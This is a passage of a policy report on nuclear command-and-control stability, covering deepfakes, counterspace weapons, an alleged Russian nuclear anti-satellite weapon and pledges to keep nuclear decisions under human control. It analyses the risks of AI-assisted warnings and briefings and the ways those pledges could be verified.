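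AI has since made fake video and audio cheap to produce. In March 2022 hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. In June 2023 Russian stations near the Ukrainian border broadcast a false address in which Putin seemed to announce a Ukrainian invasion, martial law and general mobilisation. Both governments quickly denounced the fakes, which had no visible effect on the fighting.

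A forged voice would probably not be enough to launch a weapon, because crews check codes regardless of who seems to be speaking. It is more likely to distort estimates of what an enemy intends. Suppose the chance of an attack during a crisis is 2 per cent, and intelligence officers obtain a recording of an enemy general ordering one. If such recordings turn up before half of real attacks and in only 1 per cent of other crises, the recording raises the chance to about 50 per cent. If forgers also circulate a convincing fake in one crisis out of ten, the chance is only about 9 per cent. A forensic laboratory might take a few hours to expose the fake, which would be too late for a leader with ten minutes to decide.

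Officers who know that messages can be forged can allow for this, but they will also trust genuine messages less. For example, a government that launches a missile by accident needs the other side to believe its explanation.

A fake warning that sent people fleeing from cities could look to an adversary like an evacuation before an attack. This indirect danger is more plausible than a president starting a nuclear war because of a video, which is very unlikely.

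### What nuclear forces need from satellites

Nuclear forces use satellites to detect missile launches, carry orders, find targets and navigate. Ground radars, radio and onboard navigation equipment can replace some of these services. Infrared warning satellites are among the hardest to replace, because radars detect an attack much later. The main American warning satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, where a few can cover most of the Earth.

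The Secure World Foundation sorts counterspace weapons into five kinds, which GPS World's *SWF* (2026) lists:

| Kind of weapon | How it works | Damage | What the victim may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent | A missile from the ground hits the satellite | Permanent, with debris | The missile's launch |
| Co-orbital | Another satellite approaches and rams, grabs or shoots it | Usually permanent | A close approach with no clear purpose |
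| Directed energy | A laser or microwave beam dazzles or burns its equipment | Temporary or permanent | A sensor that stops working |
| Electronic warfare | A transmitter drowns out or imitates its signals | Ends when the transmitter stops | Interference |
| Cyber | An intruder enters the satellite's computers or ground station | Temporary or permanent | Possibly only an apparent fault |

Breaking Defense's *Counterspace capabilities advancing around the globe* (2025) quotes the foundation's finding that armed forces had used only non-destructive means against satellites in current operations. The United States, Russia, China and India have all tested destructive ones. The foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from counterspace tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

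Close approaches are more common and harder to interpret. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons from 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, and reports that the orbits of the latest four match those of American national security satellites. *‘The West can’t stop me’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Washington accused Moscow of deliberately moving a military satellite close to a US-registered one with links to Ukraine. A satellite that follows another may be inspecting it, listening to it or preparing to destroy it, and its path may look the same in all three cases.

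American intelligence also believes that China already has ground-based lasers that can damage satellites in low orbit, and that it may put directed-energy weapons into space by the late 2020s. In *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Deng (2026) replies that the United States has itself publicly acknowledged placing weapons in orbit.

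### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Entanglement makes these weapons a nuclear problem even when nobody aims them at nuclear forces. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, gives examples from both sides of a war. Joined together, they could run like this:

1. Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defences intercept many of them with the help of early-warning satellites.
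2. Russia attacks the warning system so that more of its missiles get through.
3. The same satellites would warn Washington of a nuclear attack on the United States, and officers there see them failing in the middle of a war.
4. The officers suspect that Russia is clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike that American defences could no longer intercept.
5. The president threatens to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continue, or orders conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia.
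6. Russia fears for its nuclear forces and disperses its mobile missiles, which Washington may take for preparation to fire.

The United States could also escalate without misreading anything. Its policy of damage limitation depends on satellites and other sensors. If an opponent began to disable these, officials might fear that they would soon lose the chance to limit damage.

American policy makes an attack on NC3 especially risky. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to "non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on the command and warning systems of American or allied nuclear forces. The Biden administration's 2022 review was less specific, referring to a "narrow range" of strategic-level attacks. Russia's published doctrine also allows a nuclear response to an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt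 retaliation by its nuclear forces. Such threats may deter an intentional attack, but they do less to prevent an accidental one, or one by an attacker that does not know which satellites carry nuclear traffic. Acton considers nuclear threats or further conventional strikes more likely than immediate nuclear use.

Giving nuclear forces their own satellites would not remove the problem. For example, a country might put the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 2 per cent, and expect an enemy planning one to attack its warning satellites first 80 per cent of the time. If the satellites serve only nuclear forces, an enemy with no nuclear plans might attack them 2 per cent of the time, so an attack on them should raise the country's estimate of an imminent nuclear attack to about 45 per cent. If they also guide conventional defences, such an enemy might attack them 30 per cent of the time, and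 the estimate should rise only to about 5 per cent. Attacks on shared satellites are less alarming but much more frequent. In the worst case, a country loses a shared satellite and reacts as if it had served only nuclear forces.

The estimate also depends on how the attacker thinks about satellites. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that Soviet and Russian planners have seen destroying American satellites as part of a broader nuclear war plan. If so, American officers would have some reason to read a Russian attack on satellites as a sign of further escalation.

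Sceptics, including Kroenig and Massa in a brief for the Atlantic Council (2021), question how dangerous entanglement is. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) point out that states already placed nuclear and conventional systems together during the Cold War. No attack on such a system is known to have led to nuclear use, although some of the attacks have been serious. According to the Cato Institute, the United States used cyber operations against the command and guidance systems of North Korean missiles around the time of test launches. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, which came close to the kind of attack that Russian doctrine describes, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

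This record is reassuring about single attacks outside a war between nuclear powers, but it is weaker evidence about the sequence above. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that the drones were clearing the way for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The Soviet Union and the United States never fought the kind of war in which Cold War entanglement would have mattered most.

### The alleged Russian nuclear weapon for space

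In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space, but it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on placing them in orbit. The ban is in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, to which Russia is a party.

Suspicions about a Russian nuclear anti-satellite weapon have centred on Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched shortly before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russian officials said it would test equipment under radiation. According to SWP (2025), a German research institute, the US government did not believe them because the radiation in the satellite's orbit, though very high, was not high enough to justify such tests. SWP reported a current consensus that Cosmos 2553 was not a live weapon, but considered the existence of a nuclear anti-satellite programme apparently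 certain, noting that American intelligence had watched the programme for almost a decade.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated in October 2026 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. It warned that such a weapon could cause "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" (quoted in David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*).

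German journalists went further on 23 November. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) summarises their reports that a satellite called Sputnik-S, with a nuclear warhead, had stood ready near Moscow for several years. Western intelligence agencies had warned early that month that Russia could launch it within 60 days, a period that ends in early January 2027. The Kremlin's spokesman said the claims were hardly worth taking seriously. The German government said it took the reports very seriously, but its foreign intelligence service would neither confirm nor deny them, according to Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*

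In an interview for *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026), Podvig called the evidence that Russia plans anything nuclear in orbit "extremely thin". He noted that the United States had eventually said there was nothing nuclear on Cosmos 2553. He also argued that keeping a weapon in orbit is not the best way to cause a nuclear explosion in space. A missile could carry one up when needed, though its launch would give some warning. The public evidence for a development programme is much stronger than the evidence that a finished weapon is awaiting launch. If no launch takes place in January, that would not settle whether such a weapon exists. William Alberque, a former NATO official whom Cook interviewed, thinks Germany may be trying to dissuade Russia by exposing the plan, so Russia might hold back a real weapon.

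### What one explosion could do

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion caused electrical surges in Hawaii, and electrons from it became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and damaged satellites. In *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026) calculated how a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic would affect about 13,300 satellites now in low orbits.

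In the model, the initial burst of X-rays disables only 2.9 per cent of the satellites. The others accumulate damage as they pass through the belt of trapped electrons every few orbits. A quarter have failed after one day, 78 per cent after three days and 98 per cent after a week. If the satellites tolerate three times as much radiation, 72 per cent fail in the first week and 97 per cent within 15 days. Failed satellites cannot steer, so the model predicts about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with about one without an explosion.

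This is close to a worst case, because Petersen and colleagues chose the South Atlantic for the intense radiation belt that explosions there produce. Explosions over parts of the Indian Ocean would produce no lasting belt. The model also uses one tolerance for every satellite, about 40 kilorads (a measure of radiation dose), which is an average based on assumed tolerances of 10 for civilian satellites and 300 for military ones. Civilian satellites would therefore fail even sooner than the model predicts. At a constant dose rate, hardened military satellites would last more than seven times as long as the average one, and might keep working for weeks.

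The effect on nuclear stability therefore depends on which satellites a state relies on. The large American warning satellites are far above both the belt and the 2,400-kilometre reach of damaging X-rays, so they could probably still detect a missile attack. But the Pentagon is adding hundreds of satellites in low orbit for missile warning, tracking and communications, and those would be exposed. The explosion would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, which gives Russia a reason not to use such a weapon except in desperation.

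### Whether more satellites are the answer

Spare equipment protects NC3 against most attacks. Six successful strikes would blind a warning network of six satellites but remove only 2 per cent of a network of 300. An attacker has less reason to strike the larger network, and the loss of one of its satellites is less likely to look like the start of a nuclear war. Acton wrote in 2018 that the Pentagon showed little interest in rethinking its reliance on a few highly capable satellites, so the new low-orbit networks are a real change.

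Having many satellites helps less against weapons that affect many of them at once. A flaw in shared software could disable a whole network, and a nuclear explosion could destroy most of a network in low orbit. A 2026 Atlantic Council study recommends a mix of orbits, better protection against radiation and rapid replacement, according to ISS Tracker's *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns*. Petersen and colleagues found that new satellites could face radiation and debris for years after a nuclear explosion, so replacement would be slow to help. A mix of orbits would protect early warning better, since no single explosion could reach satellites in both low and high orbits. Ground radars would still work if both groups of satellites failed.

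## Commitments to keep nuclear decisions under human control

Since 2022, several governments have promised to keep people, rather than machines, in control of nuclear decisions. The promises differ mainly in scope. Some cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the warnings and briefings that lead to it.

### What governments have promised

In a joint paper for the 2022 NPT conference, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action, whether the president was deciding to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

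About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed almost the same wording at a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not endorse the document, which covered much besides nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement leaves out the actions that inform a decision or carry it out.

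The US Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision states policy but does not impose a ban. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

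Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. Neither the affirmation nor the 2022 statement legally binds his successors, though a president who dropped either would probably have to explain why.

### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico took the principle to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish and implement policies to this effect. The policies should also state that NC3 systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments should voluntarily tell relevant forums how they are implementing the policies, as far as national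 security allows.

"Demands" sounds stronger than "urges", but neither creates a legal duty, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The request for published policies is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which under the NPT means only the five that the treaty recognises, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the request does not apply to them.

Mexico stressed that its draft would cost nothing and set up no new process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). That probably won the draft some votes, but it also means nobody is responsible for collecting or comparing the policies.

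| Commitment | Who made it | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT conference paper, 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | None |
| Lima affirmation, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Congress | Nuclear safeguards, including the execution of a president's decision | National statement of policy |
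| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | General Assembly | NC3 systems, with or without AI | Recommendation |

### Control over the decision and over what informs it

The earlier example of software drafting a president's briefing shows how much the scope of a commitment matters. If the software's errors led the president to order a strike, a human would still have made the decision, and nobody would have broken the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima.

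Under the 2022 formula, people would also have to control the choice of reports if that choice is "critical to informing" the decision, which it almost certainly is. But the formula cannot rule out all automation, because computers already filter satellite signals before any officer sees them. Britain, France and the United States have not published a list of the actions they consider critical or explained what controlling them involves. The Arms Control Association points out that the nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of a human in the loop and no way to hold each other to the principle.

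The line between using AI and losing control to it is hard to draw. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) finds that many of the risks and benefits are closely connected. For instance, a filter that saves a president ten minutes does so by leaving out most of the reports. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that AI was entering early warning, intelligence and reconnaissance, and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (quoted in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)).

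The General Assembly's wording is broader than the 2022 commitment in that it applies to every NC3 system, even software that predicts when a radio will fail. But it does not cover systems outside NC3, such as a conventional intelligence system that reports an enemy dispersing its missiles. The 2022 commitment covers such a system if its report is critical to the decision.

Governments have also not specified how recent the human decision must be. Leaders who activated Perimeter in a crisis and died an hour later could be said to have decided on retaliation themselves, even if equipment issued the order. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system would have chosen among responses that a president had approved in advance. A human makes such a decision, but without knowing anything about the attack that later triggers the response. A useful definition would require an authorized person to decide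 after seeing the evidence for that particular attack.

### How states voted in 2025

The draft went first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The vote almost certainly took place on 31 October, not on 6 November as Klare writes. On 30 October Mexico's delegate expected it the next morning, and by 3 November delegates were explaining how they had voted.

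The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it, but the UN's account names only the opponents, so it does not show whether they voted in favour, abstained or were absent.

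It seems odd that Britain, France and the United States opposed a principle they had endorsed in 2022. The US delegate explained other votes to the committee, but for this one he referred to a joint explanation that France had given on behalf of all three, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The United States said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That fear cannot explain the British and French votes, because United Nations voting records show that both countries supported the companion resolution in committee.

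More likely, the three governments objected to the scope of the nuclear resolution. They had promised human control over critical actions, whereas the Assembly demanded it over whole systems and asked them to report on how they ensured it. This is an inference, but it fits events at the NPT conference the following spring.

The Assembly credited all of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states except Russia with an existing pledge. Russia may want to avoid one because its Perimeter system has an automatic mode and because Russian officials have used the system as a threat, which works better if others are unsure what it can do. North Korea told the committee that no resolution should question its status as a nuclear-armed state. Its 2022 law on an automatic strike would also conflict with the Assembly's demand if a machine started the strike. Israel explained its votes on three other nuclear resolutions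 but did not mention this one.

Some states without nuclear weapons had doubts too. Switzerland, which drafted most of the Stockholm Initiative's 2021 package, voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons. It also thought that one paragraph confused ordinary computer faults with problems particular to AI, and might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Japan, another member of the Initiative, abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in trying to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

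The Assembly put the subject on its provisional agenda for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether members adopted a second resolution on it. That autumn, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons under a separate agenda item (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

### How the language disappeared from the 2026 NPT draft

The NPT's members could have endorsed human control at their review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. An endorsement there would have had a different significance from an Assembly vote, because the conference works by consensus and all five nuclear-weapon states would have had to accept the text.

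The first draft of the final document referred to human control over nuclear weapons. It also listed measures against the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces and against interference with command and control. According to the United Nations, the president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had removed all of this by the last version, Rev.4. That version mentioned only discussions of the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, which is close to what the Stockholm Initiative had asked for in 2021.

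According to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. He writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf 2026) that Russia insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless" and that the language was missing from the version circulated on the morning of 22 May. The previous version had gone out early on 21 May, so on this account Viet removed the language in the last day or so of negotiation, when he was trying to meet every remaining objection.

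Rauf's article is openly polemical, and it is clearer that the AI language was removed than when. Flatoff and Kimball mention only two paragraphs that Viet dropped in the final round, apparently because of Russian objections. One was on North Korea's weapons and the other on the safety of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation. The AI language may have been cut from a longer paragraph that survived, or it may have been removed earlier. Flatoff and Kimball also report that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the drafts, so the other four may have been content to let Russia's objection stand, even if they had not raised one themselves.

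If Rauf is right that only Russia objected, then Britain, France and the United States were willing to accept human control in an NPT document five months after voting against resolution 80/23. This suggests they accepted the principle but disliked the Assembly's version of it.

The conference failed for other reasons, chiefly a dispute over Iran. Paragraph 15 of the final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping such language. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward. The draft did not include the human-control pledge, so members would not have adopted the pledge even if they had agreed on the text.

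The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after those of 2015 and 2022. Preparatory meetings for the next one, due in 2031, begin in 2028, and military AI will have changed a great deal by the time the conference meets.

### The call from the ban treaty's members

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans nuclear weapons for its members. On 4 December 2026, at the end of their first review conference, its 75 members called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that they warned of the risks of building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command.

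All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that it had influenced them anyway, citing a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and an expanded French law on compensating victims. Those steps concern past tests, so they are weak evidence that the call will affect how any state uses AI.

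Mexico's diplomats have provided much of the argument behind such calls. At a forum before the conference, Braulio Fausto of Mexico's UN mission said that fast AI could leave less room for deliberation and de-escalation. He added that governments, which already have to interpret each other's intentions, will now also have to track how complex software behaves. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that Fausto also accepted that AI could help identify threats more accurately.

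### What human control would require in practice

A signature on a launch order does not show that anyone checked the reasons for it. Suppose that software gives a dangerously wrong assessment in a fraction e of crises, and that the people who review it catch a fraction c of those errors. The chance that an error reaches the final decision is

e × (1 − c)

If the error rate is 5 per cent and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors, the chance that an error gets through is 0.5 per cent. If they catch only 10 per cent, it is 4.5 per cent, nine times as high. A person approves the result in both cases, so a government could truthfully declare that it keeps a human in the loop. The protection that person provides depends on working conditions that the declarations do not describe.

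Time is the hardest of these conditions to provide. If a president has two or three minutes to decide, as Lewis estimates, no rule about human control can lengthen that. A government could promise never to order a launch until officials had spent, say, 15 minutes checking the evidence, but in most scenarios it would then have to give up launching on warning. States with vulnerable missiles would resist this, so they would also need to change their forces to make a serious commitment to human control.

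Reviewers also need information that has not passed through the software they are checking. In June 1980, command posts recognised that an attack warning was false partly because satellites and radars sent data to them directly. A modern equivalent would be a separate display of raw sensor data and a few officers who could interpret it. Keeping both would cost money, and they would be an obvious target for budget cuts in a decade without crises.

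A human's power to refuse a launch depends on what the software does when nobody responds. It can wait for approval, or it can proceed unless someone objects in time. Suppose that officers would reject every false alarm they could assess, but would miss the deadline for one in five. Software that waited for approval would never launch on a false alarm, while software that proceeded without an objection would launch on one in five, even though a human had the right to intervene each time. A government that fears a decapitation strike may prefer the second design because it could still launch if the country's leaders were dead.

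Officers must also be able to reject the software's advice without ruining their careers. An officer who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why, while one who follows it can blame the machine. Commanders can reduce this imbalance by treating a well-reasoned refusal as good performance, even when the software was right.

Exercise planners could test whether people refuse by inserting false assessments without telling the participants and counting how many they catch. If officers accepted all of 60 such assessments, the planners could be 95 per cent confident that officers would catch fewer than one in 20. The result would apply only to errors the planners had thought of, and participants who knew it was an exercise might be more or less sceptical than in a real crisis. Even so, the test would measure c directly, unlike a declaration.

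Planted errors would also reduce automation bias by training officers to doubt software that is usually right. If one exercise in four contained a planted error, an officer who took part in four exercises a year for three years would meet three. Presidents need this practice most because they make the final decision, but they have the least time for it.

### Why other states cannot easily check

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, which was enough because building and deploying extra missiles takes months. But one person can change a software setting from "wait for approval" to "proceed after 60 seconds" in a moment, so a state could pass an inspection and change the setting the next day in a crisis.

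Governments would also refuse such inspections for the same reasons they keep the software secret. Even with full access, inspectors could not learn how a neural network behaves by reading it. They would have to test it on simulated attacks, which would reveal what the inspecting state expected.

Cryptography could partly help with verification. A hash function turns a program of any length into a short string of characters, and almost any change to the program produces a different string. A state could give its rival the string for its approved software, and an inspector could later check that the computer still produced the same string, without reading the code. At most, this would show that the program had not changed. The inspector would not know what the program did, whether the computer had reported its string accurately, or whether another computer was actually performing the task.

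Hardware is easier to demonstrate. An inspector could see that a launch needs two people to turn keys, and that no cable connects the keys to the computers that assess warnings. The Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers that would stop AI from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Such a barrier might prevent a conventional targeting program from sending instructions to a nuclear unit. It would have to block software without blocking a leader's genuine order, and military planners would worry that a fault could block the order too.

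Physical barriers of this kind could support the narrow promise that a machine will not launch a weapon. They would not show how software had shaped the briefing that persuaded two people to launch one. The broad promise covers that danger, which is more plausible, but is much harder to verify.

Procedures are no easier to check. A manual may require two officers to review every assessment, but one of them may sign without reading it. A government's own auditors could discover this, including those who carry out fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems, but a foreign inspector would probably see a well-rehearsed demonstration.

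### Whether an unverified pledge helps

Supporters of these pledges argue that a norm can influence behaviour even if nobody can check whether states follow it. Australia voted for resolution 80/23 and said the resolution sent "an important demand signal" for human control and openness about nuclear policies. Inside a government, an official reviewing a contract can cite the pledge to reject a feature that would bypass human approval, and an engineer can cite it when reporting such a feature.

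A pledge could also reduce the fear that a rival is already automating. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) warns that the desire for an advantage and the fear of falling behind could together push the five nuclear-weapon states into a race to adopt unproven AI. Each would have less reason to hurry if it believed the others were holding back.

A pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch should reassure a rival only to the extent that a state with automated launch would be less likely to make it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has automated its launch decisions. It also thinks that a rival with humans in charge would sign a pledge 90 per cent of the time, and that one with automated launch would sign 80 per cent of the time, because nobody could catch it lying. A signature then lowers the estimate only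 from 10 to 9 per cent. If a state with automated launch would sign only 20 per cent of the time, for fear of a leak or a defector, a signature would lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. Pledges are therefore more reassuring from states with a free press, independent auditors and officials who can safely report wrongdoing.

Critics worry that a pledge can make people feel safer than they are. A government that has promised to keep humans in charge of launch decisions may tell its public that it has dealt with the risks of AI in nuclear weapons, although the promise covers the use of AI that governments were least likely to adopt, since leaders rarely want to give up their power over these weapons. Officials may also ask fewer questions about a briefing because they know that a person will make the final choice. The Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but insufficient,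 and wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding agreement.

Both sides are partly right, but they are largely discussing different promises. A government gives up little by making the narrow promise not to automate launch decisions, and others gain some grounds to object if it breaks that promise. The promise does harm mainly when officials present it as a solution to the problem of AI advice. Making the promise binding would make it harder to abandon but would not help others verify it.

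More detail would make the existing pledges more informative. Without revealing any code, a government could publish the minimum time it allows for checking a warning, whether officers can see raw sensor data, what the system does if nobody responds, and how often participants catch planted errors in exercises. Rivals would discount some of this as propaganda. But a specific false claim is riskier than a vague one, because a leaked manual or exercise report could disprove it. The Assembly has asked states to report on how they implement their policies, and those reports could include these details, though the Assembly did not request them.

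## Other arms control and risk-reduction measures

Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches does not give them more time to decide, or protect the satellites and missiles they rely on. Other proposals try to do that, some through changes a state can make alone and others through agreements with rivals. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, catalogued a decade of official proposals and found that governments do not even agree on what counts as risk reduction. The main measures would act on the four routes to instability as follows:

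| Measure | Route it would block | Can a rival check it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews and AI risk assessments | False or ambiguous signs of attack; loss of authority | Hardly | Left to each state |
| Pledge not to interfere with NC3 | False or ambiguous signs of attack; threats to retaliation | Only when an intrusion comes to light | Not adopted |
| Ban on destructive anti-satellite tests | False or ambiguous signs of attack; threats to retaliation | Yes | Voluntary |
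| Hotlines, launch notices, shared warning data | False or ambiguous signs of attack | Yes, through daily use | Older agreements, no joint warning centre |
| Lower alert levels | Too little time; loss of authority | Depends on the method | No agreement |
| No launch on warning | Too little time | No | Russia and the United States keep the option |
| Limits on missiles | Threats to retaliation | Yes, with inspections | New START has expired |
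| Limits on missile defences | Threats to retaliation | Interceptors yes, software no | None since 2002 |

### Reviews at home

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a state's own nuclear weapons and command systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. A state can conduct one without its rivals' consent. An American commission carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. In 2025 the Stockholm Initiative encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to hold such reviews, to cover emerging technologies in them, and to discuss their safety measures with other governments.

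AI makes fail-safe reviews of nuclear weapons systems harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, points out that earlier reviewers could assume systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Software also changes more often than reviews take place. If reviewers report every five years and a contractor updates a model every three months, they examine one version in 20. It would be safer to test each version before it enters service and use the periodic review to check how the parts work together.

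The Federation of American Scientists has proposed standard US tests for AI models. Five defence and energy bodies would write the tests, and the Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM would apply them. Testers would measure how often a model produces made-up facts when processing the kind of data it would handle in service, and stage attacks on the software to see how it and its operators respond. The proposal would also bring AI specialists into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for American nuclear weapons.

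People who can write good tests may be hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a February 2026 roundtable whose participants complained that policymakers know too little about current models to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their models would behave there. The organisation suggests starting with maintenance, verification and the search for software flaws. It also warns of "function creep", in which a tool approved for a minor job is gradually used for a more sensitive one.

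A rival learns little from a fail-safe review because the findings are secret. Both countries are still safer if engineers find and remove a fault that could cause a false alarm.

### A pledge to leave command systems alone

The Stockholm Initiative also wants nuclear-weapon states to promise not to attack or interfere with each other's NC3. If they kept the promise, a conventional war would produce fewer events that look like the start of a nuclear attack, and each side could be surer that its orders to retaliate would reach its forces.

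The promise would be hard to define. If "interference" includes spying, governments would lose intelligence that can reassure them that no attack is coming. If spying is allowed, the victim of an intrusion often could not tell whether the intruder had broken the promise. Shared satellites are also a problem because a state could put a nuclear communications channel on every military satellite and declare them all off limits, which its opponent would not accept in a conventional war.

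A pledge that most states keep would also make each breach more alarming. In the earlier example, finding an intruder raised the victim's estimate of the chance of an imminent attack to 1.6 per cent if it assumed that rivals often break in just to watch, but to 16 per cent if it assumed that they rarely do. The pledge would make intrusions rarer, so the victim's estimate after finding one would be closer to the higher figure. The pledge would therefore need a channel through which the victim could quickly ask for an explanation.

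Two agreements between Moscow and Washington are partial precedents. A 1971 agreement requires them to tell each other about signs of interference with their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. New START protected the satellites and other equipment each side used to monitor the other. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, this commitment helped give both governments confidence, but it lapsed with the treaty. Negotiators at the 2026 NPT conference removed a reference to interference with command systems from the draft, so no international text supports the broader pledge.

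### Anti-satellite tests

A ban on tests that destroy satellites would be easy to verify, because ground radars can track the debris. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct such tests with missiles launched from Earth, and that December 155 states in the UN General Assembly called on others to make the same promise. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Russia and China prefer a treaty against placing weapons in space. American officials have objected that nobody could verify such a treaty and that it would not cover weapons on the ground.

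A ban on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles would have a modest benefit for nuclear stability. States would keep the missiles they have already tested, and some missile defence interceptors can also hit satellites in low orbit, as the United States showed in 2008 by destroying one of its own. The ban would not cover jamming, lasers, cyberattacks or close approaches. It might do most good in the high orbits used by the main warning satellites. No state has yet destroyed a satellite there, and a state that could not test a weapon at that height would be less sure the weapon worked.

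### Hotlines, launch notices and shared data

Crisis-communication measures have unusually broad support among nuclear powers. Opatowski found that proposals for such measures came mainly from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states and some states without nuclear weapons, and that many would preserve or extend Cold War agreements. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers accidents, unidentified objects on warning screens and planned missile launches towards the other country. A 1988 agreement requires Russia and the United States to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so despite suspending New START.

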